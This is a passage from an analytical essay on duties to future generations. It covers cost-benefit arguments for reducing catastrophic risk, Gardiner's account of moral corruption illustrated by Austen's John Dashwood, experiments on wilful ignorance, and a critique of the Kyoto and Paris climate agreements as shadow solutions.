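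They propose measures such as better laboratory safety, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the measures to cost the United States less than $400 billion in total over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is worth about $1.27 trillion.

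Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7 per cent, a higher rate than Nordhaus's, still leaves a benefit of $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The proposal therefore passes a cost-benefit test without counting any benefit to people not yet born, and the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus does not affect the result.

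The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their most cautious assumptions, the measures must reduce the risk by about 0.08 points to pay for themselves in benefits to living Americans, which leaves little room for error. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough.

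Their case is firmer for pandemics, because it does not depend on guesses about unprecedented events. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

If Shulman and Thornley are even roughly right, their figures, like Charles Jones's estimates for AI, suggest that burden-shifting cannot fully explain the neglect of catastrophic risk. Free-riding between countries doesn't explain it here, because the calculation counts only benefits to Americans. Andrew Leigh's other explanations fit better, namely the small political reward for prevention and the limited evidence about disasters that have never happened.

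Gardiner can reply that institutions that serve living people badly will serve future people even worse. His analysis also still applies to protection that mainly benefits later people. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges designed to help civilisation recover after a disaster. They think governments should fund these refuges only as far as present citizens are willing to pay.

### Heath's complaint about Gardiner

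Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks the problem is with philosophers rather than economists. He defends "economism", the view that the basic concepts and methods of climate economists such as Nordhaus and Stern are correct, and he accuses Gardiner of a "hypertrophied aversion" to it. Heath expects climate change to cost 10 to 20 per cent of economic output by the end of the century, but he expects growth to have a much larger effect. At 2 per cent growth a year, incomes would be about 4.9 times as high after eighty years, and still 3.9 times as high if a fifth of that were lost.

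In a review of Heath's book *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy*, Gardiner (2024) calls the accusation a strange reading of his work. He says few people object to weighing pros and cons, and that the controversy is about specific market-based techniques, including discounting. He also doubts that growth would continue as Heath expects in a world 4°C warmer, and asks whether the living are entitled to take that risk with other people's future. Weisbach complains that Gardiner misrepresents him as dismissing ethics, when he has written that philosophy can contribute important insights to climate policy.

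Gardiner's distinction answers the charge that he is hostile to economics in general, but Shulman and Thornley give Heath some support by using market-based techniques to argue for much stronger protection. Heath makes little use of this kind of argument. He treats climate catastrophe as so improbable that it should be left out of the standard calculation, whereas Shulman and Thornley show how much a small probability can matter when billions of lives are at stake.

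The deeper disagreement is about what living people owe to those who can give them nothing in return. Heath bases morality on rules that serve each participant's own interests, including the rules of pension schemes in which every generation supports the one before it. Gardiner objects that this permits "time bombs", activities that benefit one generation and severely harm a much later one. Heath accepts the implication and calls it "not a bug, but a feature" of his view.

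## John Dashwood's broken promise: how moral corruption works

Few people are as open as Heath. Gardiner worries more about those who still profess a duty to later generations but talk themselves out of what it requires. His main example is a conversation in Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* (1811).

### Four steps down from £3,000

On his deathbed, Henry Dashwood asks his son John to look after Henry's second wife and their three daughters. John promises "to do every thing in his power to make them comfortable". He can easily afford it, since he already has money of his own and the family estate will now bring him another £4,000 a year. The four women have £10,000 between them, which will yield about £500 a year. John decides to give each half-sister £1,000. The total of £3,000 is nine months' income from the estate. He thinks about the gift for days without regretting it before his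 wife, Fanny, raises the subject.

Fanny says that the £3,000 gift would rob their little boy, Harry, and that half-sisters are hardly relations at all. John insists that he must keep his promise, but he notes that his father named no sum and concludes that "something" must be done, though he had promised to do everything in his power. When Fanny adds that the money can never come back, he imagines Harry grown up with a large family, and halves the gift to £1,500. His mistake is to consider only what the gift costs Harry, who stands to inherit the estate, and not what his sisters need. After Fanny asks what brother would do half so much, John measures his generosity against other brothers instead of against his promise.

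The couple agree that the women can live comfortably on what they have. Henry knew what they had when he asked for help, so this is no reason to think he wanted less for them. Instead of giving £1,500, John now proposes to pay their mother £100 a year for life. He guesses that she will live less than seven and a half years, so he expects to spend under £750, half of what he has just said he can afford. He says his sisters will benefit too, but the payments would stop when their mother died.

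**From £100 a year to £50 "now and then".** Fanny objects that Mrs Dashwood is healthy and hardly forty, and that people "live for ever" when someone owes them an annuity. The couple now think the main danger is that Mrs Dashwood, whom John promised to help, will live a long time. John agrees that regular payments would take away his independence. He claims that occasional presents will help the women more, because they would only spend a dependable income. He is presenting his own convenience as a benefit to them, when a family looking for a house needs to know how much money it will have next year.

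**From £50 to fish and game.** Fanny is now sure that Henry never meant money at all, only help finding a small house and moving, and presents of food in season. She adds that four women with no carriage, no horses and hardly any servants could not spend £500 a year. Her argument is circular, because they will go without these things only for lack of money. John says he now clearly understands his father's request and will "strictly fulfil" it. He has made the promise fit what he is willing to give, and he even suspects that doing more would be "highly indecorous".

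### What moral corruption is

*Climate Change and Moral Corruption* (Di Paola, 2013) quotes Gardiner's fullest definition of moral corruption, which comes from his 2011 book and is adapted from Immanuel Kant. By this definition, moral corruption is a tendency to rationalise that casts doubt on whether a moral claim is valid or strict, perverts its status and substance to suit people's wishes, and so destroys whatever made them respect it. John never doubts that his promise is valid, but he questions how strict it is and changes its substance until keeping it would cost him almost nothing and nobody would admire him for doing so.

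*Climate dreaming*, a 2017 article about the hope that future technology will remove carbon from the air, also retells the story and defines moral corruption more simply, as "intellectual sloth, serving self-interest". This fits how little John examines his wife's arguments, but "sloth" seems the wrong word for the effort the couple put into producing them.

Gardiner lists eight strategies that can produce moral corruption. The examples here are invented.

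| Strategy | Example about existential risk |
|---|---|
| Distraction | A parliament spends its only debate on engineered pandemics arguing over which city will get the new laboratory. |
| Complacency | A minister says that nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and humanity is still here. |
| Unreasonable doubt | An official refuses to pay for monitoring of new pathogens until somebody proves that one could kill billions. |
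| Selective attention | A report on a new technology counts every job it might create and leaves out the worst possible accident. |
| Delusion | A government convinces itself that scientists will find a remedy in time, although nobody is working on one. |
| Pandering | A candidate assures voters that they can be safe without paying for anything. |
| False witness | A company tells inspectors about safety tests that it never ran. |
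| Hypocrisy | A president calls human survival the highest duty of government and cancels the asteroid survey. |

Some of these people know what they are doing, while others have deceived themselves. Self-deception is harder to expose, because an inspector can catch the company in a lie, but a government that believes its own comforting story isn't lying. Both kinds appear in the Dashwoods' conversation. Fanny panders to John when she praises his "generous spirit" while reducing the gift, and John deludes himself when he thinks he has discovered what his father really meant.

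Gardiner discusses only one strategy at length, selective attention. When a problem has many difficult parts, people can choose which ones to talk about. Politicians who want to delay can dwell on scientific uncertainty, or on calculations with a high discount rate, and say little about the scientific consensus or the harm to later generations. Everything they say may be true, which makes the distortion hard to expose. Gardiner adds that the complexity suits each generation in turn, because each can appear to take the problem seriously, for instance by celebrating a weak treaty, without admitting even to itself that it is exploiting its successors.

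### Victims who cannot answer back

Mrs Dashwood and her daughters live in the same house as John and Fanny, but John and Fanny don't ask them anything. Fanny says that "we are not to think of their expectations". Mrs Dashwood knew about the promise from her husband, and could have reminded John of his words and told him what a house would cost. The people whom a bad argument would harm have the strongest reason to look for its mistakes, and often know the most about them.

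Future people cannot correct a generation that reasons badly about them, whereas living victims can refute self-serving arguments in public, as Frederick Douglass did after escaping from slavery. Even so, the long defence of slavery shows that living victims do not always prevent such arguments.

This leaves scholars to speak for future generations, and Gardiner suspects that their theories may be corrupt too. He suggests that the commons model of climate change may be popular partly because it is convenient. It draws attention to scientific uncertainty and quarrels between countries, which make action look difficult, and away from the duties to later generations that require action.

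In his 2013 replies, Gardiner raises a similar suspicion about utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. Many philosophers favour an indirect version, in which people follow rules, such as a ban on passing severe burdens to later generations, because this produces the best results in the long run. People debating policy mostly ignore this version and instead calculate results directly, using market discount rates. Gardiner thinks this neglect may be a sign of corruption.

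He offers both suspicions only as possibilities, and there are more innocent explanations. Political scientists had long used the prisoner's dilemma to study arms races, so they may have applied it to the climate out of habit. Direct calculations may also appeal to officials because they produce a number, which a general rule does not.

### Experiments on convenient ignorance

Experimenters have tested a simpler kind of self-serving behaviour, in which people avoid learning how their choices affect someone else. The best-known study, *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), used a dictator game, in which one participant decides how much both receive and the other has no say. The dictator could choose A, which paid 6 to the dictator and 1 to the recipient, or B, which paid 5 to each. About three-quarters chose B, the fair option.

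In another version, dictators knew that they would get 6 from A and 5 from B, but not what the recipient would get. The recipient's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both players. Dictators could find out which was the case by clicking a button, at no cost. Although anyone who wanted to be fair only had to click, dictators were significantly less generous than when they had the information from the start. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

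Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that the dictators were only trying to impress the experimenters. But Lind and colleagues used a very similar design and found that as many as 78 per cent of dictators chose to look, and that the option of ignorance made no significant difference to how many acted selfishly.

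The most comprehensive figures come from *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), which combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When participants could choose whether to learn how their choices would affect others, 40 per cent avoided the information, even though it was easily available. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when experimenters provided the information. Vu and her colleagues also found evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse to protect their good opinion of themselves.

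Findings about related kinds of self-deception may be less reliable. In 2024, Robertson and colleagues failed to reproduce a well-known study of moral hypocrisy, according to FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a database of replications.

None of these experiments shows that a whole generation deceives itself. Their participants made quick, private decisions about small payments to one living person. A country argues for years about decisions that affect future generations, and its journalists, scientists and opposition parties have reasons to publish what the government would prefer not to know. The experiments also measure only the part of moral corruption that involves avoiding information. John Dashwood knows exactly how much money his sisters have, but reasons badly about it.

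Some evidence suggests how private evasion might spread through a group. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when everyone around them shares it. In another experiment, participants could choose an adviser, and the roughly one in four who preferred not to know looked for advisers who would withhold the information. Competition between advisers therefore did little to reduce ignorance. Voters may choose newspapers and politicians in the same way, but nobody has shown that this explains how generations treat their successors.

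### Objections to the diagnosis

Gardiner often writes about what "we" do. Di Paola complains that the word refers in different places to individuals, the affluent, national institutions and all of humanity. Gardiner would reply that all of them act on concerns that do not reach far in space or time. Di Paola finds this realistic but thinks it leaves out a moral difference. A company's first duty is to its living shareholders, and a government's is to its living citizens and perhaps the next couple of generations. Focusing on the near future might therefore be a fault in a private person but part of an official's job.

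Gardiner replies that owing a duty to some people first does not rule out duties to others. He thinks anyone who limits concern to two or three generations must explain why it is acceptable to severely harm the fourth for modest benefits now. John Dashwood's case supports him. John does have a special duty to Harry, which is Fanny's best argument. That duty could justify providing for Harry first, but Harry already stands to inherit a large estate, so it cannot justify giving the sisters nothing.

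Di Paola also objects that John made a promise, whereas individuals have promised nothing to future people. Gardiner answers that almost every country made such a promise by ratifying the 1992 climate convention, but this works better for governments than for individuals. His stronger reply is that "We made no promises" would be a chilling epitaph for a generation, and that John would have had good reason to help even if his father had never asked.

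A more difficult objection comes from Gardiner's own theoretical storm. If nobody has a good theory of what the living owe the future, it is hard to say which correct judgement the living have corrupted. Gardiner replies that some acts, such as risking catastrophe for a small gain, are clearly wrong even without a complete theory. His reply helps less with the loss of people who might never exist, because sincere people disagree about it.

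Di Paola doubts that clearer thinking would help much, because on Gardiner's account the storm comes from limited motives. He recommends a resolve, a firm intention to act that does not depend on what others do and that withstands second thoughts. Gardiner finds this too rigid, since a virtuous person stays open to new information. John's example also casts doubt on the proposal, because he had resolved to give £3,000 and Fanny talked him out of it in one conversation. She could not have done so if he had handed over the money on the day of the funeral.

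Another worry is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A convenient argument may still be sound. Fanny was right that Henry had named no sum, and if a rich aunt had left each sister £50,000, John could reasonably have kept his money, however greedy his motives. A suspicious motive is only a reason to check the argument again, because people tend to examine welcome arguments less carefully than they should.

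The charge of corruption is also easy to make against any opponent, and Gardiner comes close to using it this way. Dale Jamieson thinks that most people do not see their own emissions as wrongdoing. He compares emitting to ordinary behaviour that, through a long chain of causes, deprives future strangers of their bicycles. Gardiner expects people to think it is more like throwing fireworks over the poor parts of town. He adds that if they prefer the bicycle comparison, this "may itself be a sign of moral corruption". If he can explain away an unwelcome survey result in this way, it is hard to see what result would count against him.

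Accusations can also do harm. The philosopher Christopher Preston warned that talk of moral corruption makes well-meaning climate researchers defensive. Vu, who led the study of wilful ignorance, thinks that moralistic language encourages such ignorance by threatening people's self-image, though she says this still needs to be tested. Gardiner replied that his concern is public debate, not blame. His reply is sound, but it will reassure few researchers because it still implies that they are contributing to a corrupt debate.

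### People who care and still do not act

*Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"* (Hourdequin, 2026) describes many people who fail to act as morally ambivalent rather than looking for an excuse. They hold several real values that conflict, and are unsure which should come first. Hourdequin takes the term from the philosopher David Wong. For example, parents may worry about the climate but also want to take their children to distant sports competitions. A university may want to sell its shares in oil companies but fear the financial and political consequences.

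Hourdequin identifies three ways such people end up favouring the status quo. Lecturers describe the crisis to students and tell them their generation can solve it, which leaves the work to people who do not yet have the power to do it. Teachers and parents also train the young to fit into the institutions that cause the problem. And people persuade themselves that there is no alternative, as when officials insist that nobody will ever give up driving. People can use the claim that a rival will build a dangerous technology anyway in the same way.

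She also fears that Gardiner's diagnosis could become self-fulfilling. Some of her students accept his account of why governments fail, and conclude that ethics is useless and only self-interest can work. For climate change, this could mean that poor countries would have to pay rich ones to cut emissions. Hourdequin wants people to treat the moral storm as a condition they can improve. Her account also makes the diagnosis more accurate, because ambivalent people need help choosing between things they value, and exposing them as frauds would not provide it.

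### Telling corruption from honest error

Several signs can help to distinguish self-serving distortion from an ordinary mistake or a sincere disagreement.

- **Uneven scrutiny.** People demand strong evidence for unwelcome claims and accept welcome ones on trust. John never questions Fanny's certainty about what his father meant. Officials who want proof that a technology is dangerous, but need none that it is safe, are doing the same.
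- **Standards that shift when costs appear.** A high price is a good reason to buy less protection, but it is no reason to think that the danger is smaller. Anyone whose estimate of a risk falls on hearing what it would cost to prevent has changed the wrong number.
- **Errors that all point one way.** Honest mistakes should sometimes go against the person who makes them. If John's second thoughts had been as likely to raise the gift as to lower it, he would have lowered it four times in a row in only one conversation in sixteen.
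- **Missing alternatives.** Gardiner uses the term "creative myopia" for cases in which people defend an option with strong moral reasons after ruling out, for weaker motives, other options that those same reasons support better. A government might call shelters the only way to save humanity from nuclear war, having refused to discuss reducing its arsenal.

Researchers could test for the second sign by giving two groups of officials identical evidence about a danger, then telling one group that prevention would be cheap and the other that it would be expensive. If the second group judged the evidence to be weaker, cost would be distorting its judgement of the facts. A ministry could guard against this by having its experts record their estimate of a risk, and the level of risk at which they would act, before anyone worked out what prevention would cost.

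Discount rates allow a similar check. An official who discounts the benefits of every project at 7 per cent may be wrong about the future but is at least consistent. If the official instead uses 7 per cent for pandemic prevention and 3 per cent for a dam in the minister's home district, he or she should justify the difference.

These signs are only evidence, since new information can give an honest person good reason to change a standard. They also work badly when a whole society shares the same convenient assumption, because everyone then applies it evenly. But outsiders can still compare how the society treats equal risks to different people. If engineers must design a bridge to withstand the worst flood in a thousand years, but may build a waste store that will probably leak after two hundred, someone should ask why the people crossing the bridge deserve so much more care than the people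 who will be exposed to the leak.

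## Climate agreements from Kyoto to Paris: measures that only appear to solve the problem

Moral corruption can shape treaties as well as arguments. A government that wants credit for protecting later generations, without the expense, can sign an agreement that mainly protects people alive today and present it as protection for their descendants. This would be a shadow solution, which Gardiner describes in *We Never Had Paris* as a proposal that neglects the real ethical problem and addresses "the much more limited concerns of those with the power to influence policy". He treats shadow solutions as a form of pandering.

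A shadow solution may still involve real action, and the people who negotiate it may be sincere. Elisa Morgera, the UN special rapporteur on climate change, suspects that climate talks are stuck partly because a generation of lawyers and negotiators believes in good faith that small adjustments will eventually work.

### Three versions of the commons problem

In his 2011 book, Gardiner pointed out that the commons problem among countries changes with the people whom governments actually serve. He distinguished three versions:

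- Under stewardship, each government protects all its citizens, including those who will live centuries from now.
- Under generational bias, each government considers only its living citizens, or perhaps only the older and more powerful ones, and only what will happen in their lifetimes.
- Under elite bias, political and business leaders promote their own interests over the next few elections or business cycles.

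A treaty can solve one version and fail badly at another. The following figures are invented, and show the total effect on all countries.

| | Cost to the living | Benefit to the living | Benefit to successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest treaty | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Strong treaty | 10 | 6 | 60 |

Governments that count only the living gain 2 from the modest treaty and lose 4 from the strong one, so they choose the modest one. They may even overcome the temptation to free-ride, so that every country signs and keeps its word. But if they also counted their successors, the modest treaty would be worth 4 and the strong one 56. This shadow solution is hard to recognise because the modest treaty does bring successors a benefit of 2, so the leaders who sign it can truthfully claim to have helped them.

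The bias also affects which measures governments choose. Gardiner expects older decision-makers to favour technology that reflects sunlight, forty-year plans for adapting to warming, and military spending, all of which could help them within their lifetimes. Deep cuts in emissions would do more for later generations.

He also expects shadow solutions to improve with time. In a simple model in the 2011 book, he predicted very weak action from 1990 to 2009 and modest action from 2010 to 2029. From 2030 to 2049, governments would cut emissions more seriously but put their main effort into adaptation, military spending and research on cooling the planet. Each generation could then say it was doing better than the last.

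### Kyoto

In the 1992 climate convention, developed countries voluntarily promised to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but they did not keep the promise. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they accepted binding targets that would have cut their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States withdrew in 2001, and the remaining countries made large concessions to Russia and Japan to save the agreement.

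The countries with Kyoto targets produced about 30 per cent of global emissions, so a 5 per cent cut by all of them would have reduced the world total by roughly 1.5 per cent. Some targets also required little new effort. The European Union was always likely to meet its own, because Germany and Britain had made large cuts in the early 1990s for other reasons. Canada missed its target and withdrew.

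After negotiators rescued Kyoto in 2001, the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, declared that "we can go home and look our children in the eye". Gardiner replied in a 2004 article that Kyoto was at best a cautious policy for people who would be around for another twenty to forty years, and that at worst it created a comfortable illusion of progress that would get in the way of a solution.

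The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre answered that Kyoto was a first step and that his scepticism was "unwarranted". This was a reasonable view in 2004, because the targets were not yet due. But governments later abandoned Kyoto's binding targets instead of building on them, so the second step that her argument depended on never came.

### What governments agreed in Paris

Countries tried and failed to negotiate a stronger successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen in 2009. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate plan and revises it every five years. Together, the countries aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C, to try to limit it to 1.5°C, and to reach net-zero emissions in the second half of the century. Net zero means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as people still emit.

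In his article on Kyoto, Gardiner listed what a better treaty would need: a tighter and falling limit on emissions, the participation of all countries, strict compliance rules tied to trade and security, and a fair division of the burden. Paris looks good by the first two standards. Governments agreed that each new plan should go further than the last, and the agreement covered more than 90 per cent of global emissions in 2015.

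The Paris Agreement's main weakness is that nothing connects the common aim to the national plans. No country has to take on a particular share of the cuts or justify its share by a common standard. Countries also measure their cuts from different years, which makes the plans hard to compare. Just before the Paris meeting, analysts expected the first plans to lead to between 2.6 and 3.6°C of warming. China, the largest emitter, aimed for its emissions to peak by 2030, which gave it extra time to increase them. India promised to reduce emissions per unit of economic output and estimated that its plans would require at least $2.5 trillion.

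A country that breaks its promise under the Paris Agreement faces no penalty, and the committee that promotes compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Every five years, starting in 2023, governments hold a "global stocktake" that measures only their collective progress. Supporters of the agreement had hoped that publicity would shame countries that fell behind, but this is difficult because the stocktake does not identify them.

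Late in the Paris talks, the United States objected to a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" take the lead in cutting emissions. The French hosts changed the word to "should", which is legally weaker, and called the original a typographical error. Even with this change, the United States has since left the agreement twice.

By 2023, more than 70 countries had also set net-zero targets, many of them for about 2050. A leader who announces such a target in 2021 leaves most of the work to later governments, seven of them if each serves four years. This is buck-passing on a small scale, between governments instead of generations. Shahar and Schmidtz, who disputed Gardiner's storm metaphor, observe that the official who makes a promise is applauded, while a successor has to keep it.

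Rich countries have also been slow to keep their financial promises to poor ones. They reached their target of $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late, and loans reportedly made up about 70 per cent of that year's funding. In 2024 they promised $300 billion a year by 2035, although independent experts had suggested about $1.3 trillion.

A fairer deal among people alive today would not necessarily protect later generations. According to India's plan, the average Indian used energy equivalent to 0.6 tonnes of oil in 2011, compared with a world average of 1.88. Burning more coal could meet a just claim by poor people today but harm their descendants. Gardiner worries about "unholy alliances", in which rich and poor people now alive share the benefits of fossil fuels while harming later generations. He tentatively identifies some signs of this in the Paris process.

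### What "on track" means

Nobody knows exactly how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the climate, so analysts attach probabilities to their forecasts. Gardiner cites the 2024 figures from Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses national climate policies.

| Chance of staying below the figure | Warming by 2100 | Chance of reaching or exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7°C | 1 in 2 |
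| About 66% | 3.0°C | 1 in 3 |
| 90% | 3.6°C | 1 in 10 |

All three rows describe the same future emissions. The group's headline was that the world was on track for 2.7°C, but warming was as likely to exceed that figure as to fall below it. Likewise, if governments aim for a 50 per cent chance of staying below 2°C, they can do everything they planned and still have an even chance of exceeding it.

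Science can estimate these probabilities, but how much risk to impose on later people is a moral question. Gardiner thinks an even chance is "shamefully irresponsible", 66 per cent is little better, and 90 or 95 per cent would be more appropriate. A higher standard requires faster emissions cuts, and a government might argue that the extra cost would fall on people who are already poor. Gardiner objects that governments and analysts have adopted the lower standards without publicly making any such argument.

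The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which publishes a yearly report on the gap between climate promises and climate goals, normally uses 66 per cent. In 2025 it added figures for 90 per cent to its main graph, which Gardiner calls a major ethical improvement. He reports these figures in *Paris in a Stormy Climate*:

| What countries do | Warming with a 10% chance of being exceeded | Top of the error bar |
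|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 3.3°C | 4.6°C |
| Also keep their unconditional pledges | 2.9°C | 4.0°C |
| Also keep pledges that depend on conditions such as foreign aid | 2.8°C | 3.9°C |
| Also keep their net-zero pledges | 2.3°C | 2.9°C |

Half of the one-degree improvement from the top row to the bottom comes from the net-zero pledges, which have the latest deadlines. Of the six largest emitters, only the European Union reduced its emissions in 2024. UNEP estimated that keeping to a 2°C path would now require a cut of 35 per cent by 2035.

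### UNEP's defence of Paris

UNEP's 2025 report nevertheless rejects the charge that the Paris Agreement has failed. It cites lower projected emissions, countries' progress on net-zero pledges, better governance and accountability, and the faster spread of renewable energy.

Gardiner has a low opinion of the last three. The net-zero pledges are voluntary promises about the distant future, and governments have a poor record of keeping such promises. UNEP itself wrote in 2023 that most countries had no credible path from 2030 to their net-zero targets. He regards the Paris system of governance as an obstacle because it has absorbed much time and effort. Renewable energy has grown, but so has total energy use, and fossil fuels still supply more than 80 per cent of it.

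UNEP's strongest reason is the fall in projected warming. According to the official report of the 2023 stocktake, expected warming by 2100 fell from 3.7–4.8°C in 2010 to 3.0–3.2°C in 2015 and 2.4–2.6°C in 2022. Gardiner objects that this compares Paris with the wrong baseline, because governments set out to prevent dangerous warming, which they defined by the limits of 1.5 and 2°C, and they are about to miss the lower one. He compares UNEP to a sports coach who promises a championship, misses the playoffs and then claims credit for beating a couple of weak teams. He adds that UNEP's graphs show current policies as the worst case, although governments could reverse them and burn more fossil fuel.

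He also questions whether Paris caused the improvement, since countries often pledge what they already intend to do. AEI's critical article *Reassessing the World’s Climate Victories* reproduces the boldest claim for Paris, that without it the world would still be heading for up to 5°C of warming. Progress often has other possible explanations. In *How Paris climate accord sparked a green revolution*, the columnist Lara Williams credits the agreement with starting the rapid growth of electric vehicles, but says that people in Ethiopia, which spends about $4.5 billion a year on imported fuel, are buying them mainly to save money.

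### Where the defence has force

Most climate damage increases with each fraction of a degree, whereas a team either reaches the playoffs or misses them. If expected warming has fallen by a degree or more, future people will be much better off even though governments miss their target. The coach comparison also assumes that the team can hire someone better. Replacing the Paris Agreement makes sense only if governments would accept something stronger, and in Copenhagen they could agree on very little.

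Doubts about cause and effect apply to Gardiner's accusations too. He cites UNEP's description of 2009–2019 as a "lost decade", in which emissions rose about as much as forecasters had expected if governments adopted no new climate policies. This is evidence against the UN process as a whole, but it is little evidence about Paris, which governments adopted in 2015 to deal with emissions after 2020. To show that Paris made matters worse, Gardiner would need to know what governments would have done without it.

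Some evidence suggests that the Paris Agreement helped. In *Why Paris Agreement Matters*, Wallace-Wells says it was not the main driver of rising ambition, but that worldwide agreement on the need for action was firmest in the years after it. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canadian climate policy a decade after the Paris Agreement*, Paris also led to Canada's 2016 national climate plan, though that plan did not address the expansion of fossil fuels. The Canadian case supports both the view that Paris helped and the view that it only appeared to solve the problem, since it produced a real policy that avoided the most expensive issue.

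Gardiner's strongest reply is that his analysis predicts limited progress, so limited progress cannot refute it. This is true, but it weakens his claim to have offered a bold hypothesis that events could have proved false. If inaction and modest action both confirm his analysis, only a very ambitious treaty could refute it.

The timing of costs and benefits is a better test of Stephen Gardiner's claim that governments serve mainly the living. If he is right, we would expect them to favour measures that are cheap or that pay off within a few decades, and to avoid expensive ones whose benefits come mostly after 2100. Cheap solar power and net-zero targets for 2050 both fit this pattern. If a group of large countries closed profitable coal plants decades early, mainly to limit sea-level rise in later centuries, that would be evidence against his claim.

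The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf argued in 2022 that technology has already changed the incentives. His reasoning, as Fritsch (2026) explains in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, is that renewable energy is now cheaper than fossil fuel, so living people no longer have to make a sacrifice for the future when they cut emissions. Where this is true, the conflict between generations disappears, but it is truer of new power stations than of existing ones, because closing a working coal plant early still costs living people money. Cheaper clean energy also does not stop people from using more energy of every kind.

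### Is there a simpler explanation?

In 2026 the *Canadian Journal of Environmental Philosophy* published a symposium on Gardiner's article. All the contributors accepted most of his diagnosis of Paris, but they disagreed about what it leaves out and what to do next.

Shahar and Schmidtz see the failure of Paris as normal for global diplomacy and would rather rely on what has worked before. Since 1972, the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from over 43 per cent to under 10 per cent, mainly through economic reforms in countries such as China and India rather than through a global plan. Shahar and Schmidtz hope inventors, companies and cities will reduce emissions in a similar way, and they want people to consider nuclear power seriously.

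Reducing poverty is a weak comparison for cutting emissions, because people who trade and build businesses become richer themselves, whereas most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to others. Gardiner welcomes local action but notes that no country relies on it for national defence. The claim that failure is normal does not explain why diplomacy sometimes succeeds. Shahar and Schmidtz agree that it succeeded with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The explanation may lie in who pays, who benefits and when, which are the questions Gardiner asks.

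Fritsch agrees that generations pass burdens to their successors, but says that Gardiner's account is incomplete without "economic corruption". Investors seek profit, and he cites research showing that fossil fuels often remain more profitable than renewables even where renewables are cheaper. Governments depend on companies for taxes and jobs, and companies can threaten to move if a government regulates them. This helps explain why governments that signed the Paris Agreement were later planning to produce about twice as much fossil fuel as limiting warming to 1.5°C would allow. Fritsch suggests putting energy resources and infrastructure under social ownership.

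Gardiner accepts that markets drive much of the problem, but replies that state-owned companies are among the most powerful fossil-fuel producers and that the Soviet bloc had a poor environmental record without private capital. Fritsch grants that any economic system can tempt people to pass burdens on to the future. He adds a good explanation of elite bias by identifying who benefits from delay and how they influence governments. His account explains less well why the people running publicly owned industries also do this.

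Bourban once hoped to reform the Paris Agreement by adding a formula for judging whether each country's pledge was fair. In *Climate Policy after Paris* (2026), he argues that this reform is not enough and that designing a new global system would take too long. At current rates, emissions will commit the world to 1.5°C of warming in about five years. He would focus on national governments, which can end fossil-fuel subsidies and tax carbon, and on cities, which control much of their transport, land use and waste.

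Gardiner answers that cities, companies and universities have been trying local action for decades with limited results, so the shortage of time is an objection to Bourban's plan too. He sees no need to choose between such action and new global institutions, and points out that the convention that drafted the US Constitution took only a few months. The example is encouraging but a poor guide to how quickly global institutions could be designed, because the delegates came from a handful of neighbouring states that already belonged to a union. His claim that nobody has to choose is more convincing, since a mayor who is building tram lines has no part in drafting treaties.

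Dale Jamieson argues that the public failed, not the Paris Agreement, because the agreement always depended on mass movements to push governments further. Gardiner doubts that anyone told the public this. The leaders in Paris announced a triumph in 2015, and he does not recall them warning that most of the work was still to come.

### How to recognise a shadow solution

Gardiner's case against the Paris Agreement suggests four questions to ask about any measure presented as protecting the future, though he does not give them as a checklist.

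1. **Whom does it protect?** The dates of the benefits show this better than the speeches do. A plan that prevents most of the harm expected before 2060 and little of the harm after it serves people now alive. The level of risk matters too, because leaders who accept a 50 per cent chance of failure for their descendants would rarely accept it for themselves.
2. **Does it bind when it becomes costly?** Any government can keep a promise to do what it already wanted to do. The test comes when a promise starts to hurt, and at that point Canada left Kyoto. Paris has no penalty for leaving or for falling short.
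3. **Who can check it?** Outsiders need a common standard, access to the facts and permission to say who has failed. Under Paris, independent groups can and do assess each country's plan, but the official stocktake reports only on everyone together.
4. **Does it displace stronger action?** A weak measure does most harm when people stop asking for a better one. This is the hardest question to answer, because it requires a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and it is where Gardiner's evidence against Paris is thinnest.

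A measure can do badly on the first three questions and still be a genuine first step. Its supporters can make this more credible by agreeing in advance on what will happen if the step is too small. For example, countries could agree that binding limits and trade penalties will take effect automatically if global emissions have not fallen by a certain date. In Paris, governments agreed to review their collective progress every five years but let each country decide its own next step.

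## Geoengineering, carbon removal and debt: leaving later generations to cope

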